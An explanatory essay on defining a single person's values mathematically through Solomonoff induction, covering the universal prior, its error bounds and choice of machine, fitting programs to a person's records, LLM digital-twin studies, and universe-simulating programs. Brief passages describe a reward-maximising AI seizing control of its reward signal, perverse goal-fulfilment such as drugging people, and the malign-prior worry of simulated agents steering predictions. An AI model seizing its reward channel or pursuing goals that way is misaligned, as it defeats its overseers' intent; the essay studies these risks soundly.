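# Defining One Person's Values Mathematically, and Using Solomonoff Induction to Say Which Person Is Meant

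## The problem, and the mathematics it uses

A formal specification of a person's values is a mathematical definition exact enough to pick out one ranking of every possible outcome by how much that person values it. AI safety researchers became interested in such definitions because a machine needs an exact goal, and nobody knows how to write out a human being's goals exactly. Most proposals start with a record, which is a finite body of data about the person, such as answers to questions, observed behaviour or brain measurements. They then derive the person's values from a computer program that would produce the record. Since infinitely many programs would produce any finite record, the definition also needs a rule for choosing among them. The usual rule is Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, which gives short programs more weight than long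 ones.

### Why define values by a procedure

These definitions usually aim to specify a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the standard reason for using numbers in *AI Alignment*, a talk for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Someone who would rather be in San Francisco than Berkeley, in San Jose than San Francisco, and in Berkeley than San Jose will pay for a ride from each city to the next and end up where they began. If a person's preferences have no such loops and also meet a few conditions about gambles, some assignment of numbers to outcomes will match them. The outcomes here are states of the world. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* distinguishes this kind of goal from the goal of a reinforcement learner, which maximises a reward signal and so may seize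 control of the signal.

Suppose a programmer wants a machine to promote happiness, an example from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). The programmer needs a utility function for happiness. Why not just write one?

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) examines Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train a system to recognise positive emotion from faces, voices and body language, and then build a machine to bring about as much of it as possible. Soares points out that the easiest way to score well is to manufacture huge numbers of small animatronic dolls that trigger the recogniser, a point Hibbard later accepted. The goal doesn't specify the size or moral worth of the smiling things, so the best-scoring outcome pushes both to an extreme. Each patch to the goal rules out one method, and the machine switches to the next easiest because it is still maximising the same count. If the programmer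 requires real humans, the machine drugs them, and if the programmer then forbids drugs, it stimulates the pleasure centres of their brains.

Checking the list carefully doesn't fix it, because people can only check the outcomes they think of. Soares cites an evolutionary algorithm that Bird and Layzell used in 2002 to design an oscillating circuit. It turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines, a solution the designers had not considered. Soares concludes that specifying values by hand is "difficult if not impossible". This conclusion depends on a premise he takes from Yudkowsky and does not defend in the paper, that value is fragile, meaning that getting one dimension wrong can destroy nearly all of it. But even someone who doubts this premise should find the history of patches discouraging.

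Nobody can write a rule by hand for spotting cats in video either, but machines can spot them because programmers supply examples and a learning method instead. Soares calls this a level of indirection. In the case of values, the definition refers to a person and a procedure, and the person supplies the detail. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes the general approach as specifying an AI's values by reference to, for instance, what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions.

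The blog essay *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that indirection only postpones the problem, because somebody must still choose whose brain to model, at what age, in what surroundings and for how long. Each choice is an ethical decision, even if it looks technical. That seems right, but the indirect approach requires fewer choices, and people can at least see them and argue about them. A list of values has to include every relevant dimension of value, and nothing in it shows when one is missing.

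### Defining a number without computing it

A definition can be complete even when nobody can calculate the value it defines. The same essay gives the example of n, the number of primes less than 2^(2^100). That bound has roughly 4 × 10^29 decimal digits, and no computer will ever count the primes below it. But n is still one particular whole number, and it is either odd or even, though nobody knows which.

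People can also know a lot about n. The prime number theorem says that the number of primes below a large N is close to N divided by its natural logarithm, and here that estimate is off by about one part in 10^30. So a machine whose goal depended on n could act sensibly without computing it, by reasoning about it as mathematicians do. A formal specification of someone's values is meant to work the same way. The definition fixes a utility function, and the machine that has it as a goal estimates it as well as it can.

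An algorithm could compute the prime count, given an enormous amount of time, but there are other well-defined quantities that no algorithm can compute, however long it runs. Solomonoff induction uses uncomputable quantities of this kind.

### Programs and their lengths

A Turing machine, the model of computation Alan Turing described in 1936, is a device that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a finite table of rules. Every calculation an ordinary computer can do can also be done by some Turing machine. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can imitate any other Turing machine when given a description of it. In what follows, U is one fixed universal machine, and a program is a string of bits on its input tape.

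The description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, of a piece of data x is the number of bits in the shortest program that makes U print x. It is written K(x). A million zeros have a very small K, because a short program can print zero a million times. A million coin flips almost certainly have a K of about a million, because there are too few short programs for most strings to have one. Fewer than one in 512 strings of a given length has a description ten or more bits shorter than the string itself. A random process also has a description length. If μ is a rule that gives the probability of each possible sequence, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ.

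### The universal prior

Solomonoff's idea was to predict by consulting every program at once. The universal prior gives a string x the weight

M(x) = the sum of 2^-|p| over all programs p whose output begins with x,

where |p| is the length of p in bits. The sum counts only minimal programs, so that adding junk to the end of a working program doesn't count as finding a new one. There is a concrete way to read the formula. Feed U a stream of fair coin flips. The chance that the flips spell out a particular n-bit program at the start is 2^-n, so M(x) is the chance that a universal machine fed pure noise will print something that starts with x.

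Prediction is then a division. Given that the data so far are x, the probability that the next bit is b is

M(xb) / M(x).

(These ratios add up to slightly less than 1, because some programs print x and then stop, or run on forever in silence. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, rescales them so that they behave as ordinary probabilities.)

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) presents Solomonoff induction as a combination of two old maxims. Epicurus advised keeping every theory that fits the evidence, and Ockham advised preferring the simple ones. Suppose a watch shows one o'clock. One theory is that it is one o'clock, and another is that it is three and the watch is two hours slow. Both fit the evidence equally well, so giving them equal weight would make the watch useless. Solomonoff induction keeps both but gives the second less weight, on the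 assumption that it takes more bits to state.

Suppose that only two programs fit some data x, one 20 bits long and the other 30. Their weights are 2^-20, about one in a million, and 2^-30, about one in a billion, so the odds are 2^10, or 1,024, to 1 in favour of the shorter program. If the 20-bit program prints 0 next and the 30-bit program prints 1, the predicted probability of a 0 is 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9 per cent. If the next bit turns out to be 1, the shorter program no longer fits the data, and the longer one then has all the weight.

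Both programs fit x perfectly, so those odds come entirely from the ten-bit difference in their lengths. If 1,024 different 30-bit programs all fitted x and printed 1 next, they would have the same combined weight as the single 20-bit program. When x is the record of a person and the programs are rival accounts of who that person is, small differences in the length or number of programs can greatly affect which account is favored.

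### What the error bound guarantees

The main argument for the method is a theorem that Solomonoff proved fourteen years after his first paper. Suppose some computable process μ generates the data, and compare the predictions from M with those of someone who knows μ. At each step, take the difference between the two probabilities for the next bit and square it. Then, leaving aside an additive constant,

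total expected squared error ≤ K(μ) · (ln 2)/2,

even if the sequence never ends.

The proof, as Hutter sets it out, is short. Some programs in the sum for M simulate μ, so M(x) is at least about 2^(-K(μ)) times μ(x). The natural logarithm of μ(x)/M(x) is therefore at most about K(μ) · ln 2. The average of that logarithm under μ is a sum of non-negative terms, one per bit, each measuring how badly M predicted that bit. Each term is at least twice the squared error at that step, so summing the terms and dividing by two gives the bound.

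For a process with a description length of 1,000 bits, the bound is about 347. The expected number of steps at which the prediction is off by more than 0.1 is therefore below 35,000 over an infinite future, so nearly all the predictions are good. For data with no randomness, *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* puts the number of mistakes at around K(μ), the description length itself.

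The bound is remarkable for a method that starts out knowing nothing, but it doesn't limit when errors occur, only their total, so they may fall on the predictions that matter. It also applies to an average over the data μ might produce, so the error on an unlucky run can exceed it. Nor does a small total squared error guarantee few wrong guesses. Hutter gives a case in which the informed predictor's chance of error shrinks like 1/n² and Solomonoff's like 1/n. The expected number of mistakes is then finite for the informed predictor and infinite for Solomonoff's. The bound allows this, and Hutter needed a further theorem to rule it out.

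Two limits matter more for anyone trying to define a person. First, the theorem is about predicting the next bit, and *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* says explicitly that good prediction does not require identifying the true process. A definition of someone's values does require that, or something close to it, because it depends on the chosen program's internal workings or on what the program would do in situations that never arose. Second, the record is finite. The squared error at each step can't exceed 1, so the total over a record of m bits can't exceed m, even without the theorem. If the shortest description of the process behind the record is a trillion bits long, the theorem's bound on the total is about 350 billion, which adds no information for any record shorter than 350 billion bits.

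Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, attributes the universal prior's reliability to its giving positive weight to every computable process. Other priors do this too, so the theorem doesn't show that favoring simplicity is what makes the method work. Anyone who claims that the shortest program that fits a person's record is the right one needs a separate argument for that.

### The choice of machine

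Description length depends on the choice of universal machine, U. Two programs can both reproduce every answer a woman has given so far, even though one has her go on answering as before and the other reverses all her answers after the record ends. In most programming languages the second program is longer, because it has to state the reversal and its date. But a universal machine could have that reversal built in as a basic instruction, and then the first program would need extra bits. If the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favor of the first program, a ten-bit change in relative length in favor of the second makes them even, and a twenty-bit change makes them 1,024 to 1 in favor of the second.

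The usual reply begins with the invariance theorem. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a fixed translation program, so two machines' description lengths for the same data differ by at most a constant. Sterkenburg finds this less reassuring than its supporters do. The difference per bit does shrink toward zero as the data grow if the two machines are fixed in advance, but for any particular string, one can choose machines that make the difference arbitrarily large.

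Defenders also point out that if a computable process generates the data, the predictions from any two universal priors converge to the true probabilities, and so to each other, with probability 1. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* makes the general point that the starting weights stop mattering in the long run, but notes that they can have a significant impact in the short run. A record of one person is a short run, because it ends and the definition has to pick a program based on the data it contains.

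### Uncomputability

No algorithm computes M(x). It would have to determine which programs eventually print x, but no general method can distinguish programs that run for a very long time before printing anything from those that run forever. A computer can run all programs in parallel, a few steps of each in turn, and add 2^-|p| to a running total whenever program p prints x. The total climbs towards M(x), but nobody can tell how far below M(x) it still is. Predictions are even harder to approximate, because each one is a ratio of two such totals and can rise or fall as they climb.

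Any method that runs on a computer lacks the universal guarantee. Sterkenburg presents the argument, which goes back to Hilary Putnam in 1963. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence one bit at a time by running the predictor to get its probabilities for 0 and 1, then writing down a bit to which it gave no more than one half. A computer can generate this sequence because it can run the predictor. But the predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half, so it never learns the sequence.

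The common reply is that the universal prior is an ideal for practical methods to approximate. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) takes this line, as its title announces. Sterkenburg's answer is that the label comes cheap: for any computable method whatever, there is some universal machine and some set of limits on running time under which that method counts as an approximation. Being close to the ideal can also buy less than one would expect. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) works through a toy case with two possible sequences, all ones and all zeros, in which a predictor departs slightly from the ideal on the first bit. On one standard measure of error, making the gap between predictor and ideal a hundred times smaller cuts the extra error only tenfold. (The gap itself is in relative entropy, the quantity behind Solomonoff's bound.)

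The standard replies are thus convergence for the choice of machine and approximation for uncomputability. The philosopher Sven Neth argued in 2023 that nobody can use both, a dilemma that Sterkenburg restates. Full universal priors converge because each gives some weight to every hypothesis that any other gives weight to. A computable approximation can't do that, since by Putnam's argument there is always some computable sequence it will never learn. Two approximations may fail on different sequences, and their predictions can then keep differing however much data they share. So a defender can keep convergence only by using a method nobody can run, and approximating that method removes the reason for thinking that the choice of machine doesn't matter.

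Unlike a working predictor, a definition of someone's values doesn't have to run, so its author can respond to this dilemma by accepting uncomputability and keeping the full prior. The machine that will pursue the goal must still estimate an uncomputable quantity. The full prior's advantage is convergence, but this helps little when the record is finite, so the author has to name a particular universal machine and defend that choice.

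### From extrapolated volition to the first formal proposals

The idea of defining values through a person's improved judgement predates its combination with Solomonoff induction. Yudkowsky proposed it in 2004 as extrapolated volition. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* explains it as what would result if someone started from their present way of deciding but knew more, had time to consider more arguments, or understood themselves better and had more self-control. LessWrong's article on the idea imagines a person who wants revenge on the Capulet family, but would drop the wish after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. Another campaigns to outlaw green shoes, supposedly out of kindness, but would stop on seeing a printout of the bitterness behind the campaign. Yudkowsky's best-known version, coherent extrapolated volition, applies the process to humanity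 as a whole. These accounts were not mathematical. A human reader can tell roughly what change a phrase like "knew more" refers to, but the phrase doesn't define a specific mathematical object.

Nick Bostrom named the broader approach indirect normativity and gave it a chapter in *Superintelligence* in 2014. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had already credited the term to Bostrom in a post of 21 April 2012, *A formalization of indirect normativity*. The post defines a utility function as whatever a mathematically specified human would settle on after very long reflection in an imagined environment. As far as Christiano knew, it was the first precise specification of a goal that met his "not terrible" bar, meaning that pursuing the goal without restrictions would not obviously lead to terrible consequences.

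Four months earlier, on 15 December 2011, he had published a post called *Hazards for formal specifications*. It contains an early form of what is now called the malign prior argument, the concern that much of the universal prior's weight may lie on programs containing simulated agents who steer its predictions. He did not think his later proposal was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

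## Fitting a program to the records of one person

Suppose a woman spends a year answering typed questions, and a file records every question and answer. The basic construction turns that file into a definition of how she would respond to any question, including ones she was never asked. Christiano's 2012 proposal begins with a step like this. Any later step, such as having her reflect for a very long time, requires a model of her that stays accurate even when the questions are strange.

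### From the file to a predicted answer

The plainest method treats the file as one long string x in which questions and answers alternate. To get her response to a new question q, write q at the end of x and ask the universal prior what comes next. The probability of an answer a is

M(xqa) / M(xq).

Dividing in this way conditions the prior on the record, just as it does when predicting a single bit.

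But the programs behind M have to print the questions as well as the answers, so the new question q counts as evidence. If q is bizarre, programs that made a bizarre question likely at this point gain weight over programs that favored questions like the earlier ones, and so have more influence on the predicted answer. For example, a program in which the file has passed to a new owner might gain weight.

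Solomonoff (2008), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, gives a version without this defect, which he calls operator induction. The probability of answer a to question q is proportional to

the sum over all j of 2^-|O_j| · O_j(a_1|q_1) · … · O_j(a_n|q_n) · O_j(a|q).

Each O_j is a program that takes a question as input and gives a probability to each possible answer, and |O_j| is its length in bits. The middle factors measure how well the program predicts the n recorded answers, and the last factor is the probability it gives to the new one. Since the questions are only inputs, a program's weight does not depend on how well it could predict them.

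This version treats the pairs as unordered, although a person remembers what she said earlier. Making each "question" include the whole conversation so far would fix this. The sum also has to include programs that never finish on some inputs, because no procedure can list exactly the programs that always answer. A program could therefore match the entire file and then run forever on the next question.

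Programs can fit the record to different degrees. A program that gives each of 100 recorded answers a probability of 0.9 has a penalty of about 15 bits compared with one that gives each a probability of 1. The less exact program still gets more weight if it is shorter by more than about 15 bits. People are inconsistent enough that the best model of a person will probably include some randomness.

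The definition could average over all these programs or use only the best one. A single program appeals to anyone who wants to examine it and look for a person inside, since an average gives only answers. Poland and Hutter prove in *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction* that predictions from a single chosen program also converge to the truth, but with an error bound exponentially larger than the one for averaging.

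The reason is easiest to see when every program is deterministic. If the right program has k bits, there may be nearly 2^k shorter ones. A rule that always uses the shortest surviving program may have to try each of these, discarding it only after it makes a mistake. With averaging, a wrong majority prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, so there can be at most about k mistakes. For k = 1,000, averaging makes at most about a thousand mistakes, while the number made by the shortest-program rule could have about 300 digits.

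### Three programs that fit

Program A is a model of the woman that reproduces every answer in the file. Program B is the same, except that it reverses A's answers to questions about people who don't exist yet. Nobody asked her about such people, so B fits the file just as well. Suppose the exception makes B 20 bits longer. The prior then favours A by 2^20 (1,048,576) to 1. A definition that uses only the shortest program excludes B, and one that averages over programs gives B's answer a weight of about one in a million.

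The preference for simplicity gives the right result if A describes the woman accurately. If she really does have a blind spot about future people, B is the accurate model, but the odds are still a million to one in favour of A. The prior penalises every unrecorded exception, whether or not the person has it.

A few more recorded answers about future people would fix this, but somebody has to think of asking the questions. If A gives each of her real answers a probability of 1 per cent and B makes each nearly certain, every answer shifts the odds a hundredfold towards B, and three bring the odds to about even.

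The 20 bits also depend on the choice of universal machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites an extreme result from Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter, who showed in 2015 that any policy in any environment can count as optimal under Solomonoff induction if the machine is chosen to suit it.

Program C is a worse problem than B, because more data increases its advantage over A. C models the woman together with the equipment that recorded her. Suppose the software cut off every answer at 500 characters, and 50 of her answers ran over. A models only the woman, so it would have continued those answers and needs a correction for each one to match the file. At 10 bits per correction, A needs 500 extra bits. C encodes the cut-off rule once, in perhaps 200 bits. This gives C a 300-bit advantage, or odds of about 10^90 to 1. As she answers more questions, more of her answers will run over,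 and the advantage will grow.

C is the right model of the file, because the file was produced by a woman and some software together. When asked what should become of humanity, C returns the first 500 characters of her reply.

A cut-off is fairly harmless, but the same reasoning applies to anything that can change the woman's answers before they reach the file, such as a transcriber who tidies her grammar, a filter that deletes obscenities, or an administrator who can edit the answers. C predicts what would end up in the file, so if a question would tempt the administrator to rewrite her answer, C gives the rewritten answer. A definition of her values based on C would therefore partly define the administrator's values. The shortest fitting program might even describe an entire universe containing the woman and her keyboard, a possibility Christiano raised in 2011.

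### Questions unlike any in the record

Solomonoff proved a similar error bound for operator induction. The total expected squared error over all the answers is less than k · ln 2, where k is the description length of the process that produces them. The theorem doesn't require the questions to resemble one another, so it may seem to cover strange questions too.

Solomonoff himself considers someone who questions the system about algebra until its errors are small, then suddenly switches to linguistics. The theorem doesn't imply that the errors will stay small. A process that can answer questions on both subjects has a much longer description than one that answers only algebra questions, so k is larger and the bound allows for new errors.

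The same holds for a person. Suppose a full model of the woman takes a million bits, but a process that answers only the kinds of questions in the file takes 100,000. The error bound is then about 69,000 for those questions and about 693,000 for everything. However well the predictions have gone so far, the theorem allows more than 600,000 units of error on the questions nobody has asked yet.

The definition depends on those questions. It might require predicting what she would reply on learning that she is a mathematical abstraction with centuries to think and a computer of unlimited power, and nothing in a year of typed questions resembles that situation.

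The bound also relies on the real answer arriving after each prediction, so that programs that got it wrong lose weight. Nobody can ask the real woman the strange questions, so predictions of her answers to them are never corrected. If the definition has her deliberate in many steps, a wrong response at one step becomes part of the input to the next step.

Learners that can still ask for help have a well-developed remedy. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen and Hutter, 2021) describes a program that imitates a demonstrator in an environment that never resets. The program deliberately underestimates the probability of each action the demonstrator might take, and uses the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator what to do. The paper proves that an event that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stays unlikely under the imitator, up to a bound, and that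 the requests for help rapidly become rare. A definition that relies on a fixed file has no demonstrator to ask, so even if it could detect that its programs disagree about a question, it would still have to give some answer.

The other remedy is background knowledge. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* recommends taking earlier or common knowledge into account when a sequence is short, and Solomonoff suggests building such knowledge into the universal machine by giving useful concepts short codes. For one person, the natural step is to condition first on records of many other people. Describing a human being in general then takes few extra bits, and the woman's file only has to specify which human being she is. This should help a great deal with strange questions, since people react to surprising news in many of the same ways. But it fills the gaps in her file with what people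 like her usually say, so the definition will miss anything unusual about her that the file doesn't show.

### Transcripts, behaviour and brain measurements

For a model of the woman to be the shortest program that fits her record, the record must contain enough for the model to save more bits in encoding it than the model itself takes up. Five hundred multiple-choice questions with five options each yield at most 1,161 bits. A program can store the answers in a table of that size plus a small overhead, so the shortest program that fits the record can't be much longer than the table. A model of a human being almost certainly is much longer. The table contains only her recorded answers, and its output for a new question depends on arbitrary details of how it was written.

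Free text is better than multiple choice because it holds more information. A common estimate for English is about one bit per letter, so a two-hour interview of 6,500 words holds roughly 35,000 bits. The text also contains nearly all of the relevant input, because it includes the questions.

Behaviour is more plentiful, and doesn't depend on what she is willing to say or knows about herself. But the construction needs inputs as well as outputs, and the input to her behaviour is everything she saw, heard and remembered at the time. If she leaves a party early because of a phone call that isn't in the record, the fitted program can only represent her departure as a whim or as the result of a trait she doesn't have.

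A thousand electrodes in her brain, each sampled a thousand times a second at 16 bits, would produce 16 million bits every second. Much of this would be noise, which takes about the same number of bits to encode in every program and so doesn't help tell them apart. Brain data is more useful as a constraint on how she arrives at her answers, since two programs can produce the same typed answers in completely different ways. Much of the machinery that answers familiar questions presumably answers unfamiliar ones too, so there is some reason to expect a program that models it correctly to be right about both. However, electrodes drift and amplifiers have quirks, so a program like C has more apparatus to model. Somebody also has to stipulate which pattern of activity counts as an answer.

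Brain measurements seem to be the best of these records in principle, and transcripts seem to be the easiest to use. Almost all the measured evidence comes from transcripts and questionnaires.

### How well language models predict individuals

No one can run Solomonoff induction, but researchers have tried something similar with large language models. A model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which serves as background knowledge about people. Researchers give it one person's record and ask it to answer new questions as that person would. They call the result a digital twin.

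The best-known early attempt is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. With each transcript in its prompt, a language model then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart. The model chose the person's own answer 68.85 per cent of the time, and the participants matched their earlier answers 81.25 per cent of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the widely quoted 85 per cent.

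That figure overstates how much the record helps. A 2026 revision of the study used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and reported more comparisons. With interviews and survey answers combined, accuracy was 72.8 per cent, against 79.5 per cent for the people's own consistency. But giving everyone the most common answer to each question scored 59.3 per cent, and knowing only a person's demographics scored 60.4. So the record closed about two thirds of the gap between giving the most common answers and matching people as well as they match themselves. This is still impressive, and much of it doesn't come from looking up answers, since the interviews contain an explicit answer to only about one survey question in ten, and some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten.

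The same people also played five economic games for real money, but the records didn't help predict their choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, the combined simulation's predictions were off by 0.29 on average, while predicting the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28. When people repeated the games two weeks later, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. This is the study's most worrying result for anyone hoping to derive a person's values from a transcript. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how those values turn into action when money or reputation is involved.

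Other researchers built twins from questionnaires. Twin-2K-500, a public dataset from 2025, contains more than 500 answers from each of 2,058 Americans. Its original twins reached 71.7 per cent accuracy on questions held back from the model, or about 87.7 per cent of the people's own consistency, according to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026). *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) used 500 participants from an existing German household survey and tested three models on 183 held-back questions. The best accuracy was 78.8 per cent. The best correlation between twins and people, which measures how well the twins reproduce who scores higher than whom, was 0.59.

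These accuracy figures include partial credit for near misses. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.833. Random guessing scores surprisingly well on this measure. The figures aren't comparable with the exact matches that Park's team counted on the General Social Survey.

In all of these tests, the new questions came from the same sort of survey as the old ones, or from well-known surveys and experiments. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) used less familiar questions in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited people from Twin-2K-500 back for 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects such as hiring algorithms, misinformation and luxury goods, many with newly written material. Twins given the full record of more than 500 answers scored 0.748 and twins given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, a difference too small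 to distinguish from chance. A model given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

The full record raised the correlation between twins and people from 0.145 with demographics alone to 0.197, which is still low, about the same as the correlation between height and intelligence. The German twins' 0.59 came from different people, models and questions, so we can't attribute the gap between the two figures to unfamiliarity alone. But the algebra and linguistics example would lead us to expect such a gap.

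Park and colleagues later tested for one of these failures with the newer model. A simulation given only a person's demographics agreed with a generic simulation 75 per cent of the time and with the real person 61 per cent of the time. When it was given interviews and surveys, it agreed with the generic simulation 64 per cent of the time and with the real person 73 per cent of the time. So a better model with a richer record can distinguish the individual from a generic person, at least on familiar kinds of survey questions.

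Records that weren't collected for this purpose do worse. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four models people's Facebook posts and had them fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as those people. The models' answers weren't consistently better with the posts than without them, and adding more posts didn't reliably reduce the error. For people with very high or very low scores, the models' answers often stayed near the middle of the scale. The models were old by 2026 standards (GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 among them), so newer ones might do better. But this failure is to be expected when a model uses background knowledge to fill in a thin record, and it is worst for the most unusual people.

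None of these numbers shows the limit of what can be learned from a record. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) used Twin-2K-500 with a small model, and replaced the full transcript of a person's answers with a learned representation. Exact matches rose from 57.3 to 62.3 per cent in one wave of the survey and from 55.8 to 62.6 per cent in another. The people had given no new answers, so the model had been making poor use of the old ones. An ideal reasoner would presumably learn more from the same records than any of these systems did.

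Still, there are signs of diminishing returns. Removing 80 per cent of the interview text at random lowered the newer model's accuracy on the General Social Survey only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. Kinzinger and Hartmann found that accuracy kept rising with more survey answers, but more slowly once the twin had the most informative three quarters. A model can predict answers to ordinary questions fairly well from a modest record, and a much longer record of the same kind adds little. It is therefore doubtful that more hours of ordinary conversation would settle the extraordinary questions.

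### Which version of the person

The people in Park's study changed about one answer in five within two weeks. So even a perfect model can only describe someone at a particular time, and a definition built on a record from March may differ from one built on a record from April.

This strengthens the objection that technical choices about the model are really choices about values. People are less charitable and think less clearly when they are hungry, so perhaps the model should leave hunger out. But knowing what hunger is like is part of why anyone cares about famine. Perhaps the modeled person should experience hunger but never make decisions while hungry, though somebody would have to make that choice too. The model may also need to include legs if the person thinks best on long walks.

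Fitting a program to data answers part of this, because nobody has to list the components. If hunger affects the woman's answers and the file includes her mealtimes, a program that ignores hunger needs extra bits to encode every answer that hunger explains. But someone still has to judge what goes into the record, including whether to note her mealtimes and on which days to question her. Someone also has to write the new inputs, which must either say something about her body or leave the program to guess.

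The best reply is that the definition could use a broad instruction from her instead of detailed values inferred from her answers. She might say, for example, to find out what people want and to consult them where possible. She would probably say much the same before and after lunch, or in March and in April. If so, most choices about what the model includes would make little difference to the result, even though they would change many of her particular opinions. Retest figures for survey questions don't show whether people are more consistent about instructions of this kind, but researchers could find out by asking the same people twice. This approach still requires a judgement about values, because somebody has to decide that her broad instruction should count for more than her particular opinions.

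## Finding the person in a program that describes a whole universe

The shortest program that reproduces the woman's file might contain no separate model of her. If the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe are simple, a program could compute the history of the universe, find the file in it, and print the contents. This is the first problem Christiano raised in *Hazards for formal specifications*. If a deterministic universe has a short description, the best specification of a person's behaviour will be little more than that description, and whoever wrote the definition will have learned nothing about that person in particular.

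A program that describes a whole universe can still be simple, because description length doesn't include memory or running time. A program that runs for 10^100 steps gets the same weight as a program of the same length that finishes in a second.

Mark Xu compares several ways to predict what someone will type in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. One program simulates the person and the surrounding room, another simulates the whole Earth, and another simulates the universe from the beginning of time. The universe is the largest computation but may need the shortest program. A description of the early universe may be brief, while a description of the Earth at some recent moment has to include its weather, its cities and everybody's memories. Xu thinks it possible that simulating the universe and picking out the typing is the shortest method of all, but expects the picking out to be very complicated.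 (Xu also considers a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours, a case with dangers of its own.)

### How long the pointer is

The pointer is the part of the program that specifies where to read. Numbering N things in binary takes about log2 N bits, so 33 bits are enough to single out one of the eight billion people alive. To single out a point in space and time, we can divide the observable universe and its 13.8 billion years into cells one Planck length across (about 1.6 × 10^-35 metres) and one Planck time long (about 5.4 × 10^-44 seconds), the scale at which physicists expect ordinary ideas of space and time to fail. There are about 10^246 such cells, so singling one out takes about 820 bits. For a cell of one cubic centimetre lasting one second, about 350 bits are enough. The number of bits grows slowly with the size of the universe, and a volume 10^100 times larger would add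 332 bits.

A model of the woman's brain would be far longer than the universe program. A human brain has something like 10^14 connections between nerve cells, perhaps several times more, so storing just one bit for each would take 10^14 bits. If the universe's laws and starting state took 10,000 bits (an invented figure, since nobody knows the true one), the universe program would be about ten billion times shorter.

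That comparison overstates the universe program's advantage, because the competing program doesn't have to model a whole brain. It could just store the file, like the table of multiple-choice answers. If a year of answers comes to a million words, storing them takes roughly five million bits at one bit per letter, and a rough model of the woman with a list of corrections might take somewhat fewer. The universe program is then shorter by at most about five million bits, instead of a hundred trillion, which still gives it up to 2^5,000,000 times the weight.

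The small figures for the pointer also leave out most of what it has to do. A point in space contains no text, so the program must specify which physical quantity to measure there, which values stand for a 1, when to start, and how to get from one character to the next. The 33-bit figure assumes a numbered list of people, but the laws of physics don't include one, so the program would first have to define a person in terms of particles and fields.

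In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel use "bridge rule" to mean the instructions that link a described world to one observer's data. They argue that modern physics gives no observer a special place, so the laws alone can't yield anyone's observations. For a robot, the bridge rule has to turn something like a quantum wavefunction into a camera's pixel values, and the robot's commands into movements of its arms. Kosoy and Appel think this probably takes more bits than the laws of physics do. Even if it took ten times as many, the universe program in this example would still be far shorter than a five-million-bit rival. A definition could also supply the laws of physics so that they add nothing to the program's length, but the bridge rule and the pointer would still add to it.

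### If physics involves chance

So far, the laws and the starting state have fixed a single history. If physics is random, the same laws allow countless histories, and the woman types this file in only a tiny fraction of them. The program then needs extra bits to select the right kind of history. For every event with two equally likely outcomes that had to go one way for the file to read as it does, it needs one more bit. In general,

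total length ≈ laws and starting state + bridge rule and pointer + log2(1/P),

where P is the probability that the laws produce this record at the place the pointer indicates. An atom that decays in a distant galaxy adds nothing, because P includes both the histories in which it decays and those in which it doesn't.

The events that do matter include the woman's conception, the people she happened to meet, and, long before that, the accidents that gave English its vocabulary. The bits that select a history with these events therefore encode much of what a separate model would have to state about her. If everything else in the universe program takes 100,000 bits and the separate model takes five million, the universe program is shorter only if log2(1/P), the number of bits needed to select the history, is below 4.9 million. Nobody can estimate P well enough to tell. One chance meeting may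 explain a thousand of her answers, in which case stating the meeting takes fewer bits than stating the answers. But if her choice of words depends on noise in her nerve cells, the universe program has to encode the effects of that noise, just as the separate model does. Chance events make it uncertain which program is shorter, but they don't show that the separate model probably is.

The universe program P adds up every history that contains the file, and in those histories different women, with different brains, typed the same words. A definition that averages over programs will average over these women when it is applied to a new question. This is arguably reasonable, since an ideal reasoner who had only the file would be just as unsure who typed it, but it means the definition hasn't picked out one person.

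A definition that uses only the shortest program gets a single history but has a stranger problem. The program has to specify the outcomes that affect the file, but it can fill in all the others with whatever pattern is shortest to state. Nothing that happens to the woman after the file ends can affect the file, so every quantum coin in her world might land heads from then on.

Some physicists hold that every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of history. The laws then fix everything again, but the pointer has to specify a branch. If pointer lengths follow the Born rule, the formula that gives the probability of each quantum outcome, a branch with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten bits to specify, the same number as with real randomness. Whether they do is an open question, and in *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* Christiano treats it as a test of the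 whole approach. He will have more confidence in his picture of a universe made of mathematics if weighting by description length reproduces the Born probabilities, and will tentatively reject that version of it if it doesn't.

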